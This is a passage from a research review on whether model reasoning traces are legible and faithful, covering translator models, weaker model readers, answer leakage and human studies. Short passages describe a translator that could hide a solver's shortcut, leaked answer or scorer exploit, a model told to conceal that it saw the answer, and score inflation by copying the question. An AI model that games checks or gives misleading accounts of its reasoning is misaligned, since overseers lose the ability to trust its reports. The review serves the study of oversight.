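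The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven because the solver can reason at length before the translator writes, whereas the model in the ordinary game has to produce its proof immediately. Kim and Lee concede that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the 22.3% result. A fairer baseline would let a single model reason privately and then write a proof, with the verifier seeing only the proof. If that model also reached about 57%, the benefit would come from reasoning beforehand, and a second model would be unnecessary.

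### Whether some cost is unavoidable

Even if the translator copies every one of the solver's answers perfectly, the verifier may reject some of the correct ones. Suppose the solver gets 57 problems in 100 right, but the verifier accepts only 40 of the correct translations. A user who acts only on accepted answers then gets 40 correct answers rather than 57. A useful comparison of two systems would count the correct answers accepted when both systems accept wrong answers at the same rate. Kim and Lee's figures are not enough to make this comparison.

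Such a drawback may be small in grade-school maths, where nearly every correct answer has a short proof. On harder problems, a solver may reach answers that no translator can justify in a way a weak verifier can follow. A translator also requires several rounds of training and adds computation to every answer. These are alignment taxes too in Leike's broader sense, although they don't reduce accuracy.

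There is better evidence that a single model can sometimes avoid an accuracy loss. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on puzzles and other tasks with an extra reward for what it calls sufficiency. To measure sufficiency, the researchers deleted the answer from the trace and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, solve the problem twice, once with the question and trace and once with the trace alone. The trace passed if the two answers agreed.

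Adding this reward to the reward for correct answers raised sufficiency and left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter measure that removes restatements of the question, and the improvement remained.

This is a weaker requirement than checkability. The researchers deliberately chose a strong verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which is much stronger than the models that wrote the traces. Nobody trained a model to fool the verifier, and a trace can pass with steps missing. The experiment shows that a reward for clearer reasoning need not reduce accuracy, but it does not show that a model can satisfy a weak and suspicious checker without losing accuracy.

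Sullivan and Koller's proof that a tax is unavoidable also doesn't settle whether checkability must reduce accuracy, because it concerns drift from human writing, not readability. The question remains open, and the large accuracy losses in both versions of the original game are probably a poor guide to the smallest possible loss.

### A checkable proof and a record of reasoning

The translator is prompted to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. It could therefore replace the solver's argument with a more convincing invented one and lose no reward. Even a translation that keeps the argument is written after the solver has settled on its answer, so Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard reasoning has to pass through the trace applies to the solver's own text and not to the translation.

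This does not matter if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right. A proof that 42 and 126 make 168 is valid however the solver arrived at 168. Mathematicians often publish proofs without explaining how they found the result, and readers can still check them. Kirchner and colleagues similarly argue that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. But the reader must be able to check every step. If the argument rests on evidence that the solver selected, the reader may also need to know what the solver left out and why.

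A translation is poor evidence of how the solver reached its answer. Suppose the solver writes in its trace on the library problem that it can't work out the total but remembers 168 from a similar question. Training a translator to convince the verifier could reward it for leaving that out and writing the multiplication and addition instead. A reader could then correctly accept the answer but wrongly conclude that the solver can do such problems. Such an omission would matter much more if the trace revealed that the solver had found a leaked answer or was trying to exploit how a program scored its work.

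In *CoTranslator*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) show how convincing this kind of rewriting can be, although they use it to produce training data for smaller models. They gave a strong model each problem and its answer, and told it to write a solution that concealed that it had seen the answer. The solutions often mentioned the answer anyway or took shortcuts that relied on it. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter translator on about 35,700 pairs, each matching one of these solutions with a correct one that the strong model had written without seeing the answer.

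A language model that rated the texts found fewer mentions of the expected answer, fewer shortcuts and more complete, independent derivations in the translations than in the originals. The answer also appeared later in the translations. They were better training data for a small model, which averaged 27.5% on six maths benchmarks after training on them, compared with 21.7% after training on the untranslated solutions. But the model that wrote the original text already knew the answer, and a reader of the translation would have fewer clues to that.

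Comparing the steps would be a stricter test than checking that the answers agree. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) rewrites traces in shorter and longer forms, represents each version as a graph of the steps, their values and the links between them, and checks that the graphs match before comparing accuracy. A similar check on Kim and Lee's translator would catch an invented argument, and probably the missing addition. It would keep the translation faithful to what the solver wrote, but the solver's trace may itself be post-hoc.

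*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a more ambitious translator, which would recover the reasoning from traces written in a model's private code. Until something like that works, anyone who needs both a proof and a record of the solver's reasoning should keep the original trace alongside the translation. Freezing the solver helps because it is then never trained to write traces that satisfy the verifier. But a solver trained only for correct answers may write a trace that few readers can follow.

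## What a weaker reader takes from a trace

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues published an experiment to test whether a weaker reader follows a trace or copies the answer from it. They gave readers growing portions of each trace and recorded when each reader first got the answer right and whether the answer had already appeared in the trace by then.

### Ten portions and two ways of reading

Three models wrote the traces: GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The four readers were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM3-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. "Weaker" here means less accurate, and a weaker reader can be larger than the model that wrote the trace. The numbers in the names give billions of parameters, so the Llama reader is twice the size of either Qwen3-4B model.

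The problems came from AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. AIME is an American mathematics competition in which every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with up to ten options each. ZebraLogic contains puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and which phone they own. A ZebraLogic answer counts as correct only if every entry in the solution grid is right.

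Each author solved each problem once. The ten segments of its trace were about equal in length and, where possible, stopped at the end of a sentence. The reader attempted each portion five times, and its most common answer counted.

A problem from the 1989 AIME shows the difference between force-answer and free generation. The task is to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that the problem becomes easy for anyone who knows that *n*(*n*+1)(*n*+2)(*n*+3) + 1 = (*n*² + 3*n* + 1)². Suppose the reader is given part of a trace that ends with this identity. Under free generation, the reader can write that *n* is 28, work out 784 + 84 + 1, and answer 869. Under force-answer, the prompt continues with something like "The final answer is", and the reader must give 869 immediately.

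### Complete traces give the answer away

With the complete trace, readers were nearly as accurate as the model that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. A reader that started 40 points behind the writing model on AIME and finished 0.17 points behind would have a recovered share above 99%.

A weaker reader's correct answer after seeing a complete trace is very little evidence that the trace is legible, because a complete trace usually contains the author's answer. It is more informative to measure how much of the trace the reader needs before it starts to answer correctly.

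On AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers under force-answer came in or after the portion of the trace where the correct answer first appeared. Under free generation, 88.1% came before the answer had appeared. The same traces therefore appear to help by giving away the answer under force-answer, but by providing useful reasoning under free generation.

Readers' low success rate under force-answer before leakage is weak evidence that they failed to understand the text. Halfway through a competition problem, there may be a page of algebra left, and few models could do that in a single step. Even the model that wrote the trace might fail if forced to answer then. Force-answer is better at detecting when the text has made the answer available than at measuring how well a reader understands an unfinished argument.

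The percentages also depend on the method of detecting a leak. For AIME, Cheng and colleagues searched the trace for the correct integer. A search for 869 is unlikely to match by accident, but a search for 10 might match an intermediate result or a restatement of the question. A false match dates the leak too early, which would raise the 94.5% and lower the 88.1%.

The search can also miss the point at which a trace has nearly given away the answer. AIME questions often ask for *m* + *n*, where *m*/*n* is a fraction in lowest terms. Once a trace has established that the fraction is 25/9, the reader only needs to add the two numbers, but 34 may not appear for several more sentences. Some of the successes before leakage may have required only this addition.

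### Help before the answer appears

Cheng and colleagues found 494 cases in which a reader could not solve an AIME problem alone but solved it under free generation before the answer had appeared. They had a language model classify the first portion of the trace that led to a correct answer. The portion mainly set up an approach in 235 cases and had already derived something in 234. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers checked 50 of the labels by hand and agreed with 42, so the even split is only approximate.

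In one problem, players take either 1 or 4 tokens from a pile. The portion of GPT-OSS-20B's trace given to the Llama reader contains the rule that a pile of *n* is losing if piles of *n* − 1 and *n* − 4 are both winning, and a suggestion to compute the losing piles. The reader still had to work through the small piles, find that the losing ones leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, and count the losing piles.

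Another problem is to count the triples of non-negative integers *a*, *b* and *c* that add up to 300 and satisfy a second, longer equation. GPT-OSS-20B had reduced the second equation to 100(*ab* + *bc* + *ca*) − *abc* = 2,000,000. The cleverest step, still to come, was to use the sum of 300 to rewrite this as (100 − *a*)(100 − *b*)(100 − *c*) = 0, which means at least one of the numbers must be 100. There are 201 triples with *a* = 100, the same number with *b* = 100, and the same number with *c* = 100. The triple of three 100s is counted three times, so the total is 603 − 2 = 601.

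The Llama reader solved this problem only with the portion of the trace, which is good evidence that it could use what GPT-OSS-20B had written. But it also did a lot of mathematics itself. A smaller model might understand the same algebra and still not find the factorisation.

Luck could account for some of the 494 cases. Suppose a reader's majority answer to a problem is right one time in five, regardless of how much of the trace it sees. It will probably fail without the trace, and the problem will then count as one it cannot solve. But it gets another chance with each of the nine incomplete portions, and the probability of at least one success in nine tries is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. The first success would look like help from the trace even though the trace made no difference. A fairer comparison would give the reader nine new attempts without the trace.

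Bachmann and colleagues use a measure that is less vulnerable to this. They define the *potential* of a partial trace as the probability that a model continuing from it will reach the right answer, and they estimate it from 128 continuations. When they gave weaker models partial traces from stronger ones, as little as 20% of the trace significantly improved performance on problems the weaker model had not solved before. Cheng and colleagues also tested one of these pairs, Qwen3-0.6B reading GPT-OSS-20B. The gains before leakage are therefore unlikely to be all luck.

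Seeing more of a trace does not always help. Bachmann and colleagues also tracked the potential of models continuing their own successful traces on the 2024 AIME. Depending on the model, potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of traces. The rest contained detours, some of which sharply reduced the chance of success before the model recovered. A reader that fails when given half of a trace may therefore have understood it, but failed because it continued a detour.

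Some traces also had a potential close to zero until very near the end. Bachmann and colleagues link these almost entirely to lucky guesses, where the model gives a correct answer that its reasoning does not support. They found this pattern in 20% of the successful traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and none from Qwen3-32B. Even a very capable reader cannot derive the answer from the reasoning in such a trace.

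### Prior knowledge and partial answers

On MMLU-Pro, readers often did not need the author to state the answer, because the question lists the options and they could rely more on their own knowledge to pick the right one. A trace can also help by ruling out options. If only two of ten remain, a reader that guesses between them will be right half the time. Success before leakage is therefore weaker evidence of scaffolding on a multiple-choice test than on AIME, where a blind guess has one chance in a thousand of being right.

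In ZebraLogic, the model writing the trace usually fills in the grid one entry at a time and may not write out the whole solution until the end. Cheng and colleagues count a full leak only when the complete answer appears in one continuous statement, so a trace could reveal nearly every entry without counting as one.

A language model therefore recorded when each correct entry first appeared. When the reader first answered correctly, it had seen an average of 82.8% of the entries under force-answer and 37.7% under free generation. Simple elimination may be enough to complete a grid that is more than four-fifths full. For example, if two of three residents have a house, the third must live in the remaining one. When just over a third of the grid is filled in, the reader usually has to go back to the clues.

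Free generation therefore gives better evidence on ZebraLogic that readers can continue unfinished reasoning. But it also makes it easier for the reader to solve the puzzle without using the trace, so the no-trace baseline matters more here.

### Deleting the answer

Another approach is to remove the answer from the trace rather than look for the point where it appears. In January 2026, Pal, Bau and Singh, in *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, exchanged traces among five reasoning models, which they call NRR (1.5 billion parameters), OpenT (7 billion), OSS (20 billion), QwQ (32 billion) and DAPO (32 billion). OSS is GPT-OSS-20B again. Each model answered with no reasoning, with its own trace, and with a trace from each of the other models. The researchers tested every trace both in full and after OpenAI's o4-mini had deleted the sentences that stated the answer.

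The tests used 100 medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench and 100 items from a set of general tasks in which a model must infer an instruction from examples. The table shows the effect of the deletion on the medical calculations, measured by the percentage of exactly correct answers from the two smallest models. With their own traces, OSS scored 43% and QwQ scored 41%.

| Text given to the reader | NRR (1.5B) | OpenT (7B) |
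|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 13 | 24 |
| OSS's full trace | 39 | 40 |
| OSS's trace without the answer | 26 | 44 |
| QwQ's full trace | 41 | 40 |
| QwQ's trace without the answer | 34 | 37 |

Taking its score with its own trace as the baseline, NRR's recovered share with OSS's traces falls from 87% to 43% when the answers go. With QwQ's traces it falls from 100% to 75%. About half of NRR's apparent gain from OSS seems to depend on the stated answer, but much less of its gain from QwQ. OpenT loses nothing when the answer disappears from OSS's traces. (Its increase from 40% to 44% is four questions, which could easily be chance.)

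Some of NRR's loss, however, may come from missing reasoning rather than from having no answer to copy. o4-mini was instructed to keep every hint word for word and to remove sentences that directly stated a final answer, result or conclusion. In a medical calculation, the sentence with the final number may also contain the last step of arithmetic. It is also possible that the answer survives in a sentence that o4-mini kept as a hint.

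The traces didn't help every reader. When OSS read NRR's traces with the answers removed, its accuracy was 24%, compared with 45% when it had no reasoning text. Averaged over all five models, the same traces lowered accuracy from 29% to 23%. A capable reader can do worse by following a poor trace than by having no trace, and in this case legibility lowers accuracy.

### Scoring explanations that give away the answer

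Researchers faced the same problem before there were reasoning models. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied short explanations that accompanied a model's answers to common-sense questions and to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Simulatability* means how well an observer can predict a model's output. Their observer was a small language model, T5-Base, and they left the explanations intact but changed how they scored them:

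1. The observer predicts the model's output from the question alone, then from the question and the explanation. The explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference.
2. The observer also predicts the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. The researchers average the scores for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, then take the simple mean of the two averages.

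Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The observer's correct predictions rise from 60 to 88 with these explanations, a gain of 31 percentage points, and fall from 5 to 3 with the other 10, a loss of 20 points. The overall gain is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is (31 − 20) ÷ 2, or about 6, because it weights the two groups equally.

The adjustment can reverse the conclusion. On the sentence task, the observer predicted one model's output 93.7% of the time when given its explanations, but the explanations' adjusted score was −15.8. Those that didn't leak tended to mislead the observer.

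Hase and colleagues did not consider leakage a fault. They estimated that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence task. But half of the score then depends on the remaining 15% or 3% of explanations, so it is sensitive to a few odd cases.

This would be a serious problem for long reasoning traces. A good trace often restates the question and then derives the answer in full, so an observer could work out the answer from that text alone even if someone had deleted the last line. The test would mark such a trace as leaking because it does not distinguish an explanation that gives away the answer from one that is simply complete. For traces, whether the answer appears explicitly is a narrower and probably more useful criterion, despite the trouble with near-leaks.

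### Agreement, including agreement on a wrong answer

Hase and colleagues' observer tries to predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. Similarly, Pal and colleagues' main measure is *consistency*, the proportion of pairs of models that give the same answer. They argue that a good explanation should lead different readers to the conclusion its author intended.

Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the right answer to a question is 36. Without a trace, two of five models answer 36 and the other three give three different wrong answers. Accuracy is 40%, and one of the ten pairs of models agrees, so consistency is 10%. Then all five read a trace that leads to 42. Four now answer 42, and the fifth still answers 36. Accuracy falls to 20%, but six of the ten pairs agree, so consistency rises to 60%.

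In the experiment, reading a shared trace substantially increased consistency on both sets of problems, including when o4-mini had removed the answers. Accuracy rose for some combinations of models and fell for others. Pal and colleagues also tried ensemble traces, in which one or more models propose several options for the next sentence and another model picks the least surprising one. These often improved consistency further, but no method improved accuracy for every pair of models.

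Agreement on a wrong answer can be as good evidence of legibility as agreement on a right one. If a trace contains a mistake in the third step, a reader that understands and trusts the text should reach the author's wrong answer. A reader that gets the right answer has either noticed the mistake or not followed the text. Recovered share counts only correct answers, so it leaves out agreement on wrong ones.

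Models may also agree because they share errors that have nothing to do with the trace. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that a shared bias towards a particular explanation could undermine their measure as a guide to what people would find useful. Comparing agreement with and without the trace corrects for some of these errors, but a trace could also trigger a mistake that all the readers are prone to. Agreement therefore doesn't assure a user that the readers' answers are correct.

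Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces. Their ratings for clarity, ease of following and confidence were more closely related to consistency between models than to accuracy, but this evidence is only suggestive because the ratings compared just four sources of traces. The participants rated OSS's traces 1.16 points lower for clarity than DAPO's, although the five models averaged about the same accuracy with both once the answers were removed (39% and 38%). The models could apparently use text that people found much less clear.

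### Agreement as a signal to stop

Agreement does have one practical advantage, since it can be measured without knowing the right answer. Cheng and colleagues used it to decide when a strong model could stop reasoning. Under their one-step rule, the model stops at the first portion of its trace where all the readers give the same answer. The two-step rule requires the readers to give that answer for two portions in a row. If they never agree, the model finishes the trace.

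The table shows the results for four readers under force-answer. The change in accuracy is relative to the author's own.

| Problems | Rule | Change in accuracy (points) | Share of trace used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | One-step | −11.93 | 67.83% |
| AIME | Two-step | +1.51 | 81.56% |
| MMLU-Pro | One-step | −7.48 | 52.04% |
| MMLU-Pro | Two-step | −2.76 | 67.29% |
| ZebraLogic | One-step | −3.75 | 85.57% |
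| ZebraLogic | Two-step | −0.56 | 93.87% |

With two readers and the one-step rule, an AIME trace would end about halfway through, but accuracy would drop by almost 27 points because two weak models often agree briefly on a wrong answer. Requiring four models to agree twice prevents most of these errors and still shortens the trace by nearly a fifth.

On AIME, much of the improvement from requiring two-step agreement comes from waiting until the author has written the answer. With four readers, 91.67% of two-step agreements came after the answer had appeared, compared with 66.89% of one-step agreements. So the stricter rule mostly detects that the author has reached an answer and is now checking it or repeating itself. That may save money, but it is a weak test of whether the readers understood the reasoning. Stopping then also cuts off the author's checking, which occasionally finds a mistake.

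Stopping early is riskier on MMLU-Pro, where even the two-step rule loses almost 3 points. Readers agree earlier there, partly because they start with similar knowledge, so an early consensus may reflect the answer they would have given without the trace. If the author was about to correct a common misconception, the rule would stop the trace too soon.

Free generation allowed earlier stopping on AIME. With four readers and the two-step rule, it used 73.67% of the trace and lost 0.74 points. But each reader also writes its own continuation, which may be long, and Cheng and colleagues counted only the author's text. They also applied the rules to traces that were already complete, so they did not measure what a working system would save.

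They warn that several readers can agree on the same wrong answer and recommend further checks where mistakes would be costly. Adding readers helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the existing ones. In this experiment, two of the four readers and two of the three trace authors were Qwen3 models. With a more varied group, agreement might have been rarer but more trustworthy.

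## People as readers of model reasoning

Most readers in these experiments are small models, which are cheap and quick to test. The studies that used people gave them different tasks: rating a trace, finding a mistake, or saying which earlier sentence made the model write a later one. Someone could do well at one task and badly at another, so it matters which task a result comes from.

### Rating a trace

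Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate four kinds of text about questions on overlapping dates. A typical question lists a man's jobs and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The four kinds of text were:

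- *R1 traces*, the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering.
- *Summaries* of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, which had a limit of 100 words.
- *Explanations* that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact, with the question, the R1 trace and the answer in its prompt.
- *Verified traces*, which a program assembled from a template. Each names the relation between the dates and quotes the fact that gives the answer.

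Each person saw five examples of one kind of text, so each kind had 25 raters. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, from *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a longer paper by the same researchers.

| Statement or question | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
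| It helped me understand why the model concluded as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How hard did you have to work? | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |

(The paper calls these medians, but figures such as 3.46 look like averages.)

R1's raw traces came last on every measure, but their clarity scores were above the middle of the scale, so the raters found them difficult but not incomprehensible. The verified traces scored highest on every statement about clarity, although raters reported working harder on them than on the summaries or explanations.

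The second and third rows show how little such ratings can reveal about a model's reasoning. People rated the verified traces highest for explaining why the model reached its conclusion, but a program had written those traces, so they contained no model's reasoning. People rated the R1 traces lowest for completeness, although these were the only texts a model had written while working out its answer. Raters may have meant that they couldn't follow the R1 traces, rather than that steps were missing. Bhambri and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the question about gaps and another about consistency with the given facts. Neither question can measure whether a trace reflects what produced the answer, because raters can't tell that from the text.

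The researchers also trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of text, always paired with the correct answer. R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. Verified traces, which people liked best, gave the lowest accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training text for performance and write explanations for people separately.

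That may be good advice, but a model in training learns to produce similar text and doesn't have to follow the argument. Bhambri and colleagues trained models on traces that named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong facts before giving the right answer. Nobody could get the right answer by following these traces, yet Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9% accuracy after training on them, compared with 52.9% after training on verified traces and 60.3% after training on answers alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the false traces did slightly worse than the verified ones. How well a trace works as training material is therefore poor evidence of whether people or models can follow it.

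### Finding the faulty step

When people are asked to find errors, researchers can mark their answers. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 undergraduates on solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps and had to name the faulty step in any they judged wrong. The students had no time limit, whereas Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds.

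Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located the error 66.1% of the time. Other students saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram with arrows between quantities, and scored 85.6% and 85.2% on those two measures. Two other interactive formats, one showing a step at a time and one resembling computer code, scored in between. The differences among the three interactive formats were not statistically significant, so the diagram may not be what helped. All three placed the problem beside the solution, listed its key figures and gave each quantity its own colour.

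The judgement scores are less impressive than they look, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong and a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The share of faulty solutions that students accepted is a more useful measure. The plain-text group's score of 73.5% means about 7.35 correct judgements out of ten, at most one of which can be for the only sound solution. The group therefore caught between 6.35 and 7.35 of the nine faulty solutions and accepted the other 18% to 29%. The students had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, and they spent about a minute on each solution, which was a few lines of arithmetic.

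Zhou and colleagues report identical overall test statistics for judgement, error location and response time, which is probably a copying mistake. I would not expect a correction to remove the 19-point difference in locating errors, because it is so large, but the smaller differences are less secure.

Readers can also judge a model's answer correctly while understanding its reasoning poorly. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people three traces from DeepSeek-R1, one as raw text and two in visual layouts. One problem was to find the number of years between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422. With raw text, 17 of the 18 correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, which is unsurprising when readers can do the subtraction themselves. Their summaries of the model's strategy were weaker, with a median score of 1 out of 2, compared with 1.5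 for both visual layouts. Only 11 of the 18 found where the model became confident in its answer.

### Naming the sentence that made a difference

In August 2025, Levy and colleagues gave people the hardest of these tasks. Their 80 participants all had degrees and English as a first language. Each answered 50 questions based on traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. For each question, participants saw a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the one the model would have needed to write the target. As a hint, they also saw the opening of the sentence that the model wrote when the crucial one was missing.

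The correct answers came from the same deletion test as in the example about James's sprints. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how similar the old and new versions of the target were. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change, and the researchers left out the cases in between. They checked 200 ratings by hand and agreed with all of them. Every question had one option whose deletion changed the target and three whose deletion did not.

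Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

Pooling the answers helped only a little. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and those choices were also right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is not a possible score on 25 questions.) That much agreement means people shared an idea of how the text fitted together rather than answering at random, but their idea usually differed from the result of the deletion test.

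Accuracy depended more on which model wrote the trace than on anything about the participants. When they picked the sentence that seemed most important, they were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces but 20.9% of the time on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

This is good evidence against inferring a model's dependencies from a plain reading of its trace. It is much weaker evidence that people can't follow the argument, because a sentence can support a conclusion logically without passing the deletion test. In the trace about James's sprints, a participant who chose the line that gives the 60 metres would have understood the arithmetic but still been marked wrong.

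The test can also count a change of order as a dependency, because it compares only the next sentence. Without the line announcing a step-by-step approach, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". The model might have stated the 60 metres one sentence later and continued with the same calculation.

Levy and colleagues also had to exclude the sentence immediately before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence may write it again. In an ordinary argument, the next sentence often depends most clearly on that one. The problems were also easy, and both models solved all of them. On harder problems, where the model needs its written steps more, the deletion test might agree better with the logic of the text. The researchers expect their result to hold in other fields but leave that to future work.

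### Length, self-correction and abrupt jumps

Studies of tools for reading traces show more clearly what people struggle with. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, aged 21 to 31, after they had examined a trace containing errors. The users complained that the text was long and repetitive, that corrections and branches made it hard to connect premises with conclusions, and that some steps jumped abruptly. The sample was small and unusually well prepared, but the complaints fit what others found.

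Much of the length comes from checking. In the traces used by Felder and colleagues, verification and refinement made up 65% of the steps on a simple maths problem and 88% on the question about the truce. People who read the raw text typically misjudged this share by 14.6 percentage points. The near-perfect estimates from people who used the visual layouts mean little, because those layouts displayed the share. One participant said that insights could go unnoticed "because I just give up on reading it".

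Self-correction creates a different problem, because the reader has to remember which statements still apply. Chen and colleagues describe a 97-step calculation in which an early mistake in borrowing led to impossible values, such as a digit of 10. The model repeatedly adjusted earlier digits. Someone who reads only one passage may not know whether a later one replaces it.

A tentative statement can also become a confident one without any explicit correction. In another trace, the task is to find which New York Yankees player had the most walks in 1977. The model first gives statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure", then restates them as facts with no new evidence. A reader who skims could easily see only the confident version. The model also gathers information about one candidate, Roy White, but drops him without making the comparison, so the reader can't tell whether it ruled him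 out or left him out by mistake.

Tools can help with some of this, but the evidence for them varies. Chen and colleagues had 16 people try their system, which draws the links between steps and flags likely errors. Users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating mistakes, but no comparison group read the raw text. In a technical test on 13 traces, the system caught 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Felder and colleagues did compare their layouts with raw text, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their summaries and labels, so a person using them is partly reading another model's account of the trace. Better understanding with such a tool is evidence that the tool helps, but the trace itself may be no more legible than before.

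### Can a small model stand in for a person?

The best evidence that a weaker model can stand in for human readers is still the 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, in which training against a small verifier also made solutions easier for people to judge. They also cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who trained models only to be persuasive and found that this could help both human and model judges.

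These results are averages, though. People's accuracy can rise over several rounds of training even if the solutions that fool them are not the ones that fool the verifier. Anyone using a small model as a substitute for people would want to know whether it has trouble with the same solutions. The evidence about deliberately deceptive solutions is also weaker, because it comes from the flawed pilot.

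Later measures have been tested less on human readers. Kim and Lee did not test their translated solutions on people, and Cheng and colleagues used only models as readers. Roytburg and colleagues' transfer utility depends on finishing an incomplete trace, a task that none of the human studies described here included. Small models might be good substitutes for people at finding errors but not at finishing traces.

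Pal and colleagues found that models could use traces that people rated as much less clear, which is another reason for doubt. But the people did not have to solve anything, so this is only weak evidence of a mismatch.

Background knowledge is one likely cause of such mismatches. A small model may fill a gap that would stop a person because it recognises a formula most people have never seen. This is especially likely if its training data resembled that of the model that wrote the trace. People have the advantage on other subjects. Users in the survey by Chen and colleagues checked doubtful claims in a web browser, which a small model given only the trace cannot do.

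Tests with small models probably overestimate how legible long traces are to people, because people run out of patience. A trace that repeats the same check six times could score well with a small model but be almost useless to a busy reviewer.

The effect of fluent style is harder to predict because it can mislead both people and small verifiers. The ratings that Bhambri and colleagues collected suggest that people readily accept a short, tidy text as complete. A small verifier may also reward surface features, but not necessarily the same ones. Training against the verifier should remove the features that mislead it, but could leave those that mislead only people.

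Comparing small models with human readers directly would not be difficult. Zhou and colleagues already have 450 faulty solutions with the wrong step marked, and small models could try to locate the same errors. The test would show whether a model's misses predict a person's about as well as another person's misses do. Those solutions are only a few steps long, so the test would also need full reasoning traces, which are the texts that made people give up.

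## Readable text that is not the reasoning the model used

Suppose two models are asked for 17 × 24, and both write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. The first model needed those steps to get the answer, but the second had memorised 408 in training and would have given it whatever it wrote beforehand. A weaker reader will do equally well with both because the text is the same, so even a high score can't show which model used the steps it wrote.

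Legibility and faithfulness therefore need separate tests. (Translated proofs are an extreme case, since a second model writes them after the solver has finished.)

Researchers have to experiment on the models themselves to tell the two apart. If they delete the steps and ask for the answer at once, the second model will still output 408, while the first may not. Testing the reader could even be misleading. A strong model is most likely to write post-hoc text on problems that are easy for it, and a much weaker reader may gain a great deal from that text because the same problems are hard for the reader.

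### Cutting and corrupting the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. Most traces were three to six sentences long, which is short by today's standards.

One test cut the trace after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. This is the force-answer condition, with the model that wrote the trace also acting as the reader. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four made no difference to the answer.

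In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the author continued from there. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The altered trace has 20% in place of 24%. The author went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but the right answer was slightly closer.)

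The table shows results for four of the eight sets. The first two columns are averages over the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
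| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the school science questions and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. LogiQA was unusual because the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, which shows that a model can depend on its trace without benefiting from it.

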